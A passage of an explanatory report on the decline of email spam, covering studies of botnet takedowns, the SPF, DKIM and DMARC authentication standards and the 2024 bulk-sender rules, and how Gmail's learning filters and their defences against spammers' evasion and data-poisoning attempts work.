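| Kelihos variant | April 2012 | Cut off | Not significant | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp | June 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum, with Hermes-Carberp | July 2012 | Cut off | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut | January 2013 | Cut off | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Wickedness fell in the first week after six of the twelve takedowns. Over six weeks, it fell only after the Waledac, Bredolab and Rustock takedowns, and the fall after Waledac was small. Edwards and colleagues concluded that other measures were probably the main reason for the overall decline in spam.

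Some of these results contradict popular accounts. Quartz's *Spam has fallen to a 10-year low* attributed the 2011 decline largely to takedowns, such as those of Mariposa and Waledac. But Waledac could send only 1.5 billion messages a day, about 1 percent of the worldwide total Commtouch reported for late 2010. *Are takedowns an exercise in futility?* (Landesman, 2010) also found that the takedowns of early 2010 seemed to have little or no effect on spam levels.

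Both of the larger lasting falls in spam followed server seizures. If the three successes had been distributed at random among the twelve takedowns, they would have included both seizures about one time in 22. That is suggestive, but the seizures came within five months of each other, when spam was falling anyway. Edwards and colleagues did not claim that these takedowns worked because servers were seized.

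The large rises are even harder to interpret. If they were lasting effects, the five events from September 2011 onwards would together have multiplied wickedness by about six. The spamtrap instead recorded a decline, interrupted by a spike in mid-2012, so the rises either faded or had other causes. Wickedness may have risen after the Mariposa takedown because the attackers soon regained control of the botnet and used it to attack several internet providers.

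### Where the machines went

The researchers also fitted a separate model for each region of the world. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, wickedness was significantly lower in South America and higher everywhere else. After the Hermes-Carberp arrest, it fell in East Asia, South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand, but rose in most other regions. Results could also differ between neighbouring countries. After McColo, wickedness fell in Belarus and rose in Romania, Hungary and Russia. It nearly doubled in the Czech Republic in the six weeks after the Bredolab takedown.

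Edwards and colleagues suggested that botnets might migrate, because an operator who loses machines in one country has a reason to infect new ones elsewhere. The results are consistent with that idea, but they could also be due to chance. Some of these models cover only a few providers, so a single spike like the one in Pakistan could dominate them.

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) is a later study of how botnet operators respond to takedowns. It used records of downloads on 12 million computers to follow three malware operations that police and security companies targeted in late 2015. Dridex's activity increased while the authorities were redirecting its traffic. Dorkbot's network activity dropped sharply but briefly after a seizure, with no visible long-term effect. Upatre's activity fell sharply after a raid and arrests in Moscow, and some months later its operators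 were using different domains and servers. The study measured malware downloads rather than spam, but the Dorkbot case shows that seizing servers is not always enough.

### The two breaks in the decline

Edwards and colleagues also looked for dates when the behaviour of spam changed. They let the model's weights change at up to two points, tried every pair of dates and kept the best-fitting pair, December 2010 and June 2012.

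*Evidence-based Cybersecurity* (Edwards, 2016) measures how much each break improved the model using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Lower scores are better. The score was 27,277 with no break, 15,709 with one and 14,403 with two, so the first break produced about 90 percent of the improvement. The researchers did not try three breaks because the computation would have taken too long.

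They thought the first break might reflect better filters that adapted in real time. They cited evidence that filters had forced spammers into more expensive methods, such as hacking email accounts on a large scale, and that legitimate bulk mail also had trouble getting delivered in early 2011. They linked the second break to Visa's stricter rules for merchants, after which spammers complained about card processing and pharmaceutical spam declined.

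These explanations rest on timing alone, and the dates match only roughly. Google had adaptive filters as early as 2006, four years before the first break, and Visa's rules came a year before the second. According to Scientific American's *Spam Hits Lowest Point Since 2008*, Symantec had already noticed the decline in pharmaceutical spam in 2011. The model includes no measure of filtering or payment trouble, so it cannot test either explanation.

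Other events fit the dates at least as well. Rustock stopped sending spam on Christmas Day 2010, less than three months after SpamIt closed. The Hermes-Carberp arrest and the Grum takedown both came within weeks of the second break. Microsoft's incoming spam had peaked in May 2010, so the decline began before December 2010.

The second break, in June 2012, may only mark when the trap stopped being representative of the world's spam. Until mid-2012, the trap's record broadly matched that of Spamhaus. Then Spamhaus recorded a brief rise while the trap recorded a further fall. Edwards and colleagues attributed the difference to new tactics that their trap did not capture. By the spring of 2014, Cisco was reporting the most spam in three years, while the trap was still recording a decline.

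Comparing providers would help separate the effects of overlapping events. If the Rustock seizure caused spam to fall, for example, the fall should have been largest at providers with many Rustock-infected customers. In the published model, however, a takedown has the same effect on every provider, so the estimated effect also includes the effects of anything else that happened worldwide in those weeks.

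### Why security companies measured larger falls

The study and the security companies roughly agree on Rustock. Wickedness fell by 20 percent in the first week, and spam volume fell by about a third. Their results for McColo differ widely. The study found a 17 percent fall in wickedness, while most large observers measured a 60 to 70 percent fall in spam volume. In December 2008, when the study found wickedness well above its old level, Marshal8e6 still measured spam volume at about 40 percent of September's.

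The obvious explanation is that the study counts machines. If a botnet's machines each send an unusually large amount of spam, stopping it removes many messages but few senders. Zink (2012), in *The top 10 spam, malware and cybersecurity stories of 2011*, described Rustock as having a great many machines that each sent relatively little. A count of machines would therefore show the loss of Rustock more clearly than the loss of a botnet that sent more spam from each machine.

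However, Edwards and colleagues wrote in a footnote that repeating the analysis with messages per customer gave "essentially identical results", though they did not publish the figures. If the footnote applies to McColo, the difference must have another cause, most likely the trap, which they acknowledged might have recorded the activity of "only a few unsophisticated spam gangs". The formula also appears to give each provider equal weight, so a fall at a few very large providers would affect the result much less than it would affect the world's total.

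Machines can also drop out of the count without being cleaned. Help Net Security's *Spam is once again on the rise* reports that the operators of Necurs, a later botnet, used an infected computer for two or three days and then sometimes left it idle for two or three weeks. On that schedule, about one infected machine in eight would be sending spam on a given day.

The six-week limit is less of a problem than it seems, because the researchers found no significant changes after that point. But a gradual effect would be hard to detect with this model. If repeated takedowns slowly persuaded criminals that botnets were a poor investment, the resulting decline would appear as part of the general trend after December 2010 rather than as an effect of any takedown. The study is therefore good evidence that most takedowns did not produce a lasting drop of their own, but weaker evidence that takedowns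 as a whole contributed little.

People who fought spam for a living did credit the takedowns. In a January 2013 discussion on the Anti-Spam Research Group's mailing list, Grooten (2013), of Virus Bulletin, attributed the decline mostly to weaker botnets. Lewis (2013) agreed that takedowns had "made major inroads", but added that the return on botnet spam had fallen so far that operators often left their machines idle. He thought two surviving botnets, Kelihos and Festi, were bigger than Rustock or Srizbi had ever been. Both Kelihos takedowns in the table had already happened by then.

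### Other explanations for the decline

Terry Zink, who worked on spam at Microsoft, wrote in January 2012 that "nobody knows for certain" why spam had fallen. The theories he listed included the closure of SpamIt, the loss of Rustock, and the arrest of the founder of ChronoPay, a company that allegedly handled spammers' payments. He also mentioned that spammers were running smaller botnets and that more bulk mail looked half-legitimate. The last two describe how spammers adapted but don't explain why they had to.

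**Hacked webmail accounts.** Some spam had moved to webmail services. In CircleID's *Spam Is on the Decline; What Are the Implications?* (2011), Zink reported that infected computers were increasingly sending spam through accounts at AOL, Google, Yahoo or Hotmail. Spam from these services had risen since March 2010 while Microsoft's total incoming spam fell, although part of the rise came from Zink adding more addresses to his tracking. This spam was harder to filter because a receiving server can't block Gmail's addresses without losing legitimate mail. It could also distort the study, because a spamtrap records the webmail company's server and not the infected computer behind it.

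Spammers who used webmail needed accounts, so the webmail companies had some control over the spammers' costs. In early 2013 one seller charged about 3.5 cents for a Yahoo account and 30 cents for a Gmail account, according to Krebs on Security. An engineer at Cloudmark said Google was much better at preventing people from creating accounts in bulk. Cloudmark classed 22 percent of the mail from Yahoo's users as spam, compared with 6 percent from Google's.

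Zink argued that spammers had followed their audience to Facebook, Twitter and mobile phones, but said he had no measurements. The timing on Twitter doesn't fit well. The Week's *The 'dramatic' drop in spam email*, published soon after Rustock's Christmas pause, put the peak of Twitter spam at 11 percent of tweets in August 2009, almost a year before email spam peaked. People hadn't abandoned email either. Microsoft's *Spam continues to drop* reported that the company's incoming spam had fallen by more than 75 percent since mid-2010, even though the company had gained customers and was receiving more legitimate mail. A gradual change in how people communicate could have contributed over several years, but it doesn't explain a fall of two thirds in one year well.

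**Targeted fraud.** *Spam Declined in 2011 as Criminals Shift to Targeted Attacks* (Rashid, 2011) reported Cisco's view at the end of that year that criminals had moved from building botnets to attacking particular companies. Such attacks need very little email. In 2011, intruders got into the security company RSA after one employee found a message about a recruitment plan in the junk folder, where the filter had put it, and opened the attachment. The shift explains where some criminals went but not why they left mass mailing, which may have been because of takedowns, filters or payment trouble. Zink thought that spammers had become smaller and more selective because takedowns had succeeded.

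**Better-secured computers.** Cloudmark's *Botnets* noted that most botnet spam came from regions with many outdated or pirated copies of Windows. Edwards and colleagues similarly found higher wickedness in poorer countries, but the link weakened over time, perhaps because technology there was improving. Cisco found that the number of hijacked computers and networks had fallen every year since 2009. But if Lewis was right that huge botnets were standing idle, spammers still had enough infected machines.

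Internet providers can stop infected home computers from sending spam directly to recipients' mail servers by blocking outgoing connections to port 25 from home networks. Mail servers use this port to pass messages to each other. A home user normally sends mail through a provider's server, which can check the user's password before forwarding the message, but spam programs skip that step. A provider can block the port once its customers' mail programs use another one.

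Brazil introduced this nationally. *Fighting Internet spam in Brazil* (Souza and Monteiro, 2017) describes years of negotiation among providers, telephone companies, regulators and consumer groups. Mail providers first had to move at least 90 percent of their customers to the new port, and then the telephone companies blocked the old one (Faulhaber and Hoepers, *Port 25 Management in Brazil*, 2013). The deadline was March 2013. Brazil ranked first in the Composite Blocking List's count of infected addresses in 2009 and 25th by October 2013.

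The measure is attractive because it makes an infected computer much less useful to a spammer without anyone having to find or clean it. More than 90 percent of the spam leaving Brazil had come from spammers abroad who used Brazilian machines to deliver it. But the block came at least two years too late to explain the worldwide fall of 2010 and 2011.

IT Business Edge's *Kaspersky Spam Hits a Five Year Low* reports that Kaspersky attributed the further decline in 2012 mainly to filters, which it said were by then on almost every email system and made spam ineffective. Kaspersky also thought some spammers had switched to cheap, legal advertising. Because Kaspersky sells filters, it has an interest in crediting them, but its explanation could still be right.

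Several of these explanations fit poorly with what happened in 2016. In 2015, a Symantec executive told Quartz that new botnets did not seem to be replacing the old ones. In 2016, spam volume climbed almost to its mid-2010 level, according to Composite Blocking List data in SecurityWeek's *Necurs Botnet Fuels Jump in Spam Email* (2016), and Cisco researchers attributed most of the increase to the Necurs botnet. Spam volume then fell by more than half just before Christmas. Sophos' *Global spam drops by more than half* said the evidence pointed to Necurs going quiet, though nobody had proved it.

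One botnet could hardly have brought spam back if social networks, better-secured computers or better filters had made mass mailing permanently unprofitable. Payment pressure is easier to reconcile with spam's return, because Necurs sent kinds of spam that don't require a merchant account. Schultz's *The many tentacles of Necurs botnet* lists several, including banking malware, ransomware and messages promoting shares whose price the senders wanted to inflate.

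## Sender authentication and the bulk-mail rules of 2024

Email's original design lets a sender write any address in the From line, so an infected home computer can send a message that appears to come from a bank. Three standards let the receiving server check the sender's domain: SPF (Sender Policy Framework), DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) and DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance). In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring all three from bulk senders. Spam volume had peaked more than 13 years earlier, so these rules cannot have caused the decline from that peak. They may have reduced the remaining spam, but most of the results Google has published don't measure that.

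### A bank's message and a forgery of it

Suppose a bank that owns the domain bank.example emails a customer. The message carries two sender addresses. The customer sees the one in the From line, statements@bank.example. Mail servers return messages they cannot deliver to the other, the envelope address, which is bounces@mail.bank.example.

The bank has published three records in the domain name system, the public directory that also translates domain names into network addresses:

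- The SPF record lists the network addresses that may send mail with mail.bank.example in the envelope address.
- The DKIM record contains a public key. The bank's mail server holds the matching private key and uses it to add a signature to each message. The signature covers the text and some of the header lines, and includes the name of the signing domain, bank.example.
- The DMARC record contains the bank's preference for handling mail that uses its name but fails the checks, and usually an address for reports.

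The current DMARC standard, edited by Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, sets out what the receiving server does:

1. It reads the domain in the From line, bank.example, and looks for a DMARC record. If there is none, DMARC does not apply.
2. It checks whether the machine that delivered the message is on the SPF list for the domain in the envelope address.
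3. It uses the public key to check the DKIM signature, which is invalid if anyone has changed the signed parts of the message.
4. It compares each domain that passed with the domain in the From line. If they match, they are aligned. Under the usual "relaxed" setting, two domains match if they belong to the same parent domain, so mail.bank.example aligns with bank.example. The "strict" setting requires identical names.
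5. It gives the message a DMARC pass if either SPF or DKIM passed with an aligned domain.

A fraudster now uses an infected home computer to send the customer a copy of the message with a link to a fake login page. If the fraudster copies both of the bank's addresses, SPF fails because the computer is not on the bank's list. The fraudster also can't add a valid DKIM signature without the bank's private key.

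A more careful fraudster registers crook.example, puts it in the envelope address and publishes an SPF record that authorises the infected computer. SPF now passes, and DKIM can pass too, because anyone can sign a message with a key for their own domain. The customer still sees the bank's address in the From line, and the forgery fails only because crook.example is not aligned with bank.example.

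| Message | Domain in the From line | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's message | bank.example | Passes for mail.bank.example | Passes for bank.example | Pass |
| Simple forgery | bank.example | Fails | No valid signature | Fail |
| Forgery using the fraudster's own records | bank.example | Passes for crook.example | Passes for crook.example | Fail |
| Imitation from a similar domain | bank-alerts.example | Passes for bank-alerts.example | Passes for bank-alerts.example | Pass |

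The bank can choose one of three policies for messages that fail. With "none", it expresses no preference. With "quarantine", it asks providers to treat the messages as suspicious, and with "reject", it tells them that it considers the use of its name invalid. The receiving provider still makes the final decision. Under the standard, a provider must not reject a message solely because of a "reject" policy, and should treat it as suspicious if it has no other evidence. Providers should also send domain owners daily reports, which can help the bank find both forgeries and its own misconfigured servers.

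### Why forwarding breaks some checks

Providers need this discretion because some legitimate mail also fails. Herr and Levine give the example of a bank customer who has registered an alumni address. The university's server forwards the bank's message to the customer's real mailbox. SPF fails because the mailbox provider receives the message from the university's server, which is not on the bank's SPF list. The DKIM signature usually remains valid because the university has not changed the message, and one aligned pass is enough for DMARC. A bank that relied on SPF alone and asked providers to reject failing mail could lose its forwarded mail.

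Mailing lists cause more trouble because many add a footer or a subject-line tag, which invalidates the signature. If a subscriber's provider rejects the altered message, the list software may treat the subscriber's address as dead and cancel the subscription.

Mailing lists now get around this by replacing the author's address in the From line, often with the list's own. Another method, Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), lets a forwarder record the results of the checks it made when the message arrived. Google requires ARC for forwarded and mailing-list messages, but according to Herr and Levine, no such method has become widely used.

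### From voluntary standards to compulsory rules

Industry groups began working on authentication standards in 2004, according to Google's *Internet-wide efforts to fight email phishing are working* (2013). By 2013, 91.4 percent of non-spam messages arriving at Gmail used SPF or DKIM, and an update to the post puts the 2016 figure at 97.4 percent. If Gmail had refused all unauthenticated mail, it would have lost about one legitimate message in 12 in 2013 and one in 38 in 2016, which helps explain why the compulsory rules came so late.

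About 80,000 domains already had DMARC policies in 2013. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, issued the first DMARC specification in 2015 as an informational document (Misle, 2026). It moved DMARC to its standards track on 20 May 2026 (*IETF publishes updated DMARC specification*, 2026).

SPF and DKIM already existed in 2010 and 2011, so voluntary authentication could have contributed to the fall in spam in those years. Google's figures start too late to test this. But much of the spam of that period advertised pills, and spammers can do that from any domain, without impersonating a bank or another organization.

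Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. In October 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced stricter rules for bulk senders and quoted Yahoo's support for them. Senders of any size also had to meet some basic requirements, listed in Google's *Email sender guidelines*. The penalties in the table come from Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

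| Gmail's requirement | Smaller senders | Bulk senders | Penalty for bulk senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF and DKIM | One of them | Both | Delay, rejection or spam folder |
| From line aligned with SPF or DKIM | Not required | Required | Delay, rejection or spam folder |
| Encrypted connection and matching address records for the sending server | Required | Required | Delay, rejection or spam folder |
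| DMARC record | Not required | Required, but "none" is enough | No help with delivery problems |
| One-click unsubscribing from marketing mail | Not required | Required, with removal within 48 hours | No help with delivery problems |
| Complaint rate | Below 0.3% | Below 0.3% | No help with delivery problems, and fewer messages reach inboxes |

Google defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. It counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, and a sender who reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Yahoo's Marcel Becker gave no number. According to Mailgun, which sells email services, he said that any organisation that regularly sends mass messages should consider itself a bulk sender.

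The complaint rate is the share of a sender's messages that recipients report as spam. Google advises staying below 0.1 percent, or five complaints for every 5,000 messages, and never reaching 0.3 percent, or 15 complaints. Above 0.1 percent, complaints start to reduce delivery to inboxes, and the effect grows with the rate. A rate above 0.3 percent does not automatically block a sender, but Google will not help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that limit for seven days in a row.

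Google phased the rules in. It first returned temporary errors for a small portion of failing messages and planned to begin rejecting them gradually in April 2024, according to TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*. It planned to enforce the DMARC and unsubscribing requirements no earlier than June 2024. In November 2025 it began enforcing the rules more strictly, with both temporary and permanent rejections. The requirements themselves had not changed since 2024 (Satish M, 2026, *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026*).

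Microsoft's authentication rules took effect on 5 May 2025 for domains sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com, Hotmail and its other consumer services. Microsoft had announced the rules a month earlier in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025), and changed the treatment of failing mail less than a week before they took effect. Its pages still differ on the penalty. According to *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, failing messages go to the junk folder first and may be rejected later, whereas *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* describes outright rejection.

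### What Google's results measure

Kumaran reported that the 2022 requirement had cut the unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users by 75 percent. Gmail could have achieved much of that by refusing such messages, even if spammers kept sending as many.

Kumaran also gave the results of the 2024 rules to the Forbes writer Davey Winder. According to Winder's article, available as mundo1phone's *Google Confirms New Gmail Security Boost For 2.5 Billion Users* (2024), unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65 percent, senders had sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024, and 50 percent more bulk senders were following recommended security practices. The article gives no starting totals and does not explain how Google counted.

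Unauthenticated mail can fall without any fall in spam. Suppose a provider receives 100 unauthenticated messages a day, of which 65 are newsletters and 35 are spam. If the newsletters' publishers set up DKIM, unauthenticated mail falls by 65 percent and the amount of spam stays the same. Some of Google's reduction probably happened this way, since many more bulk senders had adopted the recommended practices.

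Even if all 265 billion messages had been spam, they would have been a small part of the total. In 2023 Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Spread over the first nine months of 2024, the reduction is about 970 million messages a day, or 6 percent of the 2023 figure. If all of it came after rejections began in April, it is about 1.4 billion a day, or just under 10 percent.

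Google has published one result closer to what users experience. In *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024) wrote that users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Wen credited the drop to new Gmail security features, including a language model trained on spam and phishing, so the figure can't isolate the effect of the sender rules.

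### How spammers pass the checks

A DMARC pass confirms only that the domain's owner authorised the message. Spammers can own domains, and setting up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for them is routine. The standard explicitly excludes lookalike domains, such as bank-alerts.example, and misuse of the display name, the free text that many mail programs show beside or instead of the sender's address. A reader commenting on Google's 2013 post argued that a phishing message blocked under one domain would get through under a slightly different one.

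Spam sent through hijacked or newly opened webmail accounts also passes authentication, because it comes from the provider's own servers. According to Cloudflare, which sells email security, attackers often send from Microsoft and Google for this reason.

The 5,000-message threshold is also easy to avoid. Someone with 100 domains could send 2,000 messages a day from each, or 200,000 in total, and every domain would stay below the threshold. At the prices spammers paid around 2010, the domains would have cost between $10 and $1,000. The spammer would still have to meet the authentication requirements for smaller senders, but could do so by setting up the records.

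The security company Darktrace found that 62 percent of 17.8 million phishing emails passed DMARC, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024). Darktrace sells protection against such emails, and its sample may not represent phishing in general.

TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* gives newer figures for all kinds of mail, based on messages that Cloudflare scans for its customers. In the third quarter of 2026, 89.26 percent of these messages passed DMARC, and Cloudflare classed 10.71 percent as malicious. In the second quarter, it classed 14.68 percent as malicious, but only 12.74 percent failed DMARC or came from domains without a DMARC policy. Even if all of that 12.74 percent was malicious, malicious messages amounting to another 1.94 percent of all mail must have passed. So at least 13 percent of the malicious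 mail passed DMARC, and the true share is probably much higher because legitimate messages fail too.

A rough calculation shows how much a pass helps a filter. Suppose Darktrace's 62 percent pass rate applied to the malicious messages in Cloudflare's mail in the third quarter of 2026. Of every 1,000 messages, 893 would pass, including 66 of the 107 malicious ones. A pass would therefore lower the chance that a message was malicious only slightly, from about 11 percent to 7 percent, while a failure would raise it to 38 percent.

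Cloudflare has also reported that 89 percent of unwanted messages passed authentication checks. At that rate, unwanted mail would pass about as often as mail in general, and the result would be almost useless for filtering. The two companies count different kinds of messages, so how useful a pass is depends heavily on which kind a provider is trying to stop.

Authentication and abuse can rise together. In Cloudflare's data, the DMARC pass rate rose by almost two percentage points between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the share of malicious mail doubled from 5.37 to 10.71 percent. The share classed as spam, which Cloudflare counts separately, fell from 7.35 to 4.53 percent. Changes in Cloudflare's customers or detection methods could explain some of these shifts, but the figures give no sign that better authentication reduced malicious mail.

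### What a verified domain adds

Even when authentication does not stop a message, it helps a filter by letting the provider judge a domain by its past behaviour. Suppose bank.example sends 100,000 messages and receives 20 complaints, a rate of 0.02 percent. Fraudsters send another 10,000 in the bank's name, which attract 500 complaints. A provider that cannot tell the two groups apart sees a complaint rate of 0.47 percent, well above Google's limit. If the provider counts only messages that pass DMARC, the bank keeps its rate of 0.02 percent, and the fraudsters' messages do not benefit from the bank's good record.

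A spammer's own domain develops a reputation in the same way. After enough complaints, the spammer can switch to another domain, but it will have no good history. Google advises senders to increase their volume gradually and enforces its rules faster for domains that are new to bulk mailing. Cheap domains are less useful to a spammer who has to build up a reputation slowly for each one.

*Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political* (Horne, 2026) describes a programme, due to start on 8 September 2026, that lets American political committees avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering. They have to verify who they are, meet security requirements and keep their complaint rate below 0.3 percent. Verification allows Google to withdraw the privilege from a particular committee if too many people complain, but it doesn't make fundraising emails more welcome.

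Authentication also makes impersonation harder. If the bank asks a provider to reject unauthenticated mail and the provider complies, a fraudster can no longer use bank.example and has to use a similar domain, which a customer or a filter may notice. In 2016 Google said that DMARC policies were allowing it to reject hundreds of millions of unauthenticated messages a week, and that phishers were turning to unprotected domains.

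Many domains still publish DMARC records without enforcement, meaning they don't ask providers to quarantine or reject failing mail. DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026) scanned about 5.5 million domains and found that 30.4 percent had DMARC records, but only 12.8 percent, or 42 percent of those with DMARC, had enforcement. Valimail (2026), which sells DMARC services, also puts enforcement at 42 percent and says it has stopped rising.

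Google and Microsoft both accept a DMARC policy of "none", which does not ask providers to stop forgeries of the sender's domain, so the bulk-mail rules gave senders little reason to choose a stricter one. In the first 60 days of 2024, 2.5 million domains added authentication or DMARC records, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Most marketers chose "none" and did not ask for reports, so they met the DMARC requirement but had no way to learn about forgeries of their domains.

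### What the rules cost legitimate senders

A company with technical staff can set up the authentication records once and check them occasionally, but a small business or a club may not know that the records exist. In Mailgun's survey of senders, 36.9 percent were not familiar with the new rules, though many of them may have sent too little mail to have to meet more than the basic requirements.

Some details of the rules are hard on small organisations. A charity that sends one appeal to 5,000 Gmail users is permanently classed as a bulk sender, even if it normally sends a few dozen messages a day. The complaint limit is also harsher for small mailings. If a club emails 300 members and one of them reports the message as spam, the club's complaint rate for that day is 0.33 percent, which is over the limit.

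Mistakes in authentication settings can block mail that people need. In May 2026, an adviser on Microsoft's support forum attributed Outlook.com's rejection of a lender's messages to faults in the lender's DKIM configuration (EmilyS726, 2026). Only the lender could fix the faults, so the recipient had to ask its support staff to do it.

Senders can also struggle to find out why their mail is blocked. In a comment under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, a business reported that Outlook.com was blocking its messages even though they passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Another user suggested that the domains might not be aligned. But a message cannot pass DMARC without an aligned domain, so either the business had misread its results or something else was causing the blocking.

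When forwarded mail is rejected, the recipient may have no way to fix the problem. Microsoft requires high-volume senders to pass both SPF and DKIM, whereas DMARC requires only one of them. If Microsoft applies its rule literally, a forwarded message can pass DMARC but still fail the rule because of SPF. A customer commenting under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* had used a personal domain that forwarded to Outlook.com for over 20 years. After buying event tickets, the customer never received the verification email needed to open them, and blamed Outlook.com for bouncing it. The customer had no proof, but neither the customer nor the ticket seller could have changed how Microsoft treats forwarded mail.

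## What Gmail's learning filters achieved

Authentication confirms which domain sent a message, but not whether the recipient wants it. Gmail uses filters that learn from its users to judge that. By Google's figures, these filters have kept nearly all spam out of inboxes for more than a decade. No takedown did that for more than a few months. The filters' effect on the amount of spam sent is much less certain.

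### How user reports become a reputation

Gmail first used SpamAssassin, an existing filter, but soon built its own. It kept fixed text rules only as a last resort because they are easy to get wrong. Mike Hearn, who spent about four and a half years on Gmail's abuse team, recalled one such mistake in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (Hearn, 2014). Gmail discarded the mail of an Italian woman named Olivia Gradina, whose name contains "viagra" if the space is ignored.

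*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how the new filter gave each sending domain a reputation, which was roughly the percentage of the domain's mail that was not spam. Gmail calculated it from users' clicks on "Report spam" and "Not spam" and from the filter's own earlier decisions. The clicks counted for much more, so users could correct the filter's mistakes.

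*Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a programmer's summary of the method, gives example thresholds. Mail from a domain with a reputation below 5 counts as spam, and mail from one above 80 counts as legitimate. A content filter decides the cases in between.

Reputations have to change quickly. Suppose each update combines 90 percent of the old score with 10 percent of the score for the newest mail. A spammer takes over a domain with a reputation of 85 and sends nothing but spam. After one update the score is 76.5, so the content filter starts checking the mail, but the score takes 27 updates to fall below 5. That is more than a day with hourly updates and less than half an hour with updates every minute. Hearn thought even three minutes was too slow. Gmail's first reputation system calculated scores in batches and took hours to catch up, so Google replaced it with one that updates them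 continuously.

Gmail also gives reputations to other features of a message, such as the domains it links to. If a message from an unknown network address contains a link with a bad reputation, the address gets a bad reputation too. A spammer who rents new machines but reuses an old link therefore gives the new machines' addresses a bad reputation.

Reputation is only one part of Gmail's filter. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, described a second system that learned rules from examples of spam and legitimate mail. By 2018, a spammer had to get past several methods at once. Gmail combined reputations with a large linear classifier (which adds up weighted evidence), a neural network and several undisclosed methods, according to Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018).

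Good training examples are hard to collect because many users never report anything. If only 40 percent of recipients reported a new kind of spam and Gmail treated every unreported message as wanted, it would train its filter on 60 percent of the copies as legitimate mail. Google's engineers reduced the problem by choosing training examples selectively and using methods that can learn from a few labelled messages and many unlabelled ones.

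### Probing the filter and sending it false reports

Spammers regularly test whether their messages get through. Google considered sorting the spam folder by how suspicious each message looked. This would have helped users find legitimate mail, but also shown spammers how close their messages came to reaching the inbox. Bursztein recommended giving attackers as little feedback as possible and limiting how many messages they can test.

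One spammer discovered that when an email contained the same attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy. The spammer put the names of many reputable domains in an earlier, invisible copy, hoping to make the message look legitimate to the filter.

Other spammers attacked the training data. According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Gmail recorded at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not say whether any of them changed the filter's decisions.

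Bursztein recommended three defences:

- Limit how much any user or network address can contribute to the training data.
- Run the new filter alongside the old one on the same mail before releasing it, and look for unexpected differences.
- Keep a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages, and release a new filter only if it classifies them correctly.

The first defence matters because a small share of bad data can do great damage. In a laboratory study, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1 percent of its training messages. Suppose a filter trains on 100 million reports, and an attacker wants to supply 1 percent of them. Without a limit, the attacker could send them all from a single account. If the filter accepted only one report from each account, the attacker would need a million accounts. At the black-market price in Google's *New research*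 (2015), about $170 per thousand, those accounts would cost $170,000.

### Disguised words and newer text models

Spammers also disguise the text with lookalike letters, invisible characters and misspellings. Many text classifiers divide words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so changing "pills" to "pi11s" can produce different pieces.

Google's answer was RETVec, a system designed to give similar spellings similar representations (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, *RETVec*, 2023). It converts up to 16 characters of each word into 24 binary digits each, and a small neural network compresses these digits into 256 numbers. The researchers trained this network on pairs of variants of the same word, many with deliberate typos, so that it learned to give them similar numbers. The spam classifier receives the 256 numbers instead of the vocabulary pieces.

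Google (2023) announced that RETVec had improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38 percent. Gmail was already catching nearly all spam, so it could not have started catching 38 percent more. In the researchers' test on Google's own data, the new model caught 38 percent of the spam that the old one missed, which raised the share of all spam caught by only 0.51 percentage points. These figures imply that the old model missed about 13 of every 1,000 spam messages and the new one about eight.

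The gain in everyday use may have been smaller. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* reported that missed spam fell by nearly 18 percent. Google also reported 19.4 percent fewer false positives (legitimate messages classified as spam).

RETVec made it harder, but not impossible, to fool a classifier with disguised text. In a test on news articles, automated attacks that altered characters fooled a classifier using RETVec 44.8 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for one using SentencePiece, the method RETVec replaced in the spam test.

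The language model that Google added in 2024 blocked 20 percent more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user reports each day, according to Wen. Like RETVec's figure, the 20 percent needs careful reading, because if Gmail was already blocking 99.9 percent of spam, even a perfect filter could have blocked only about 0.1 percent more of the same mail. The 20 percent must refer to something narrower, perhaps the spam that earlier models had missed, but Wen did not say what.

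The increase in reviewed reports may matter more. Spam campaigns can change hourly, and a model that reviews reports quickly could detect a new campaign before many users have seen it. But Wen did not explain how the reviews affect the filter's training.

User-reported scams fell 35 percent in late 2024, but that figure can't isolate the effect of either the language model or the bulk-mail rules. Just before Black Friday, Gmail also began using a second model to choose protections for messages it flags as risky. The number of reports depends on how readily users report scams as well as on how many reach them. The fall is still encouraging, because email traffic was surging at the time.

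### What "more than 99.9 percent" leaves out

Google said in *5 scams to watch out for this holiday season* (Bradley, 2022) that Gmail blocked more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware and protected users from nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Google repeated both figures in a May 2026 statement, which TaxHeal reposted as *How Google protecting you from scams and fraud*.

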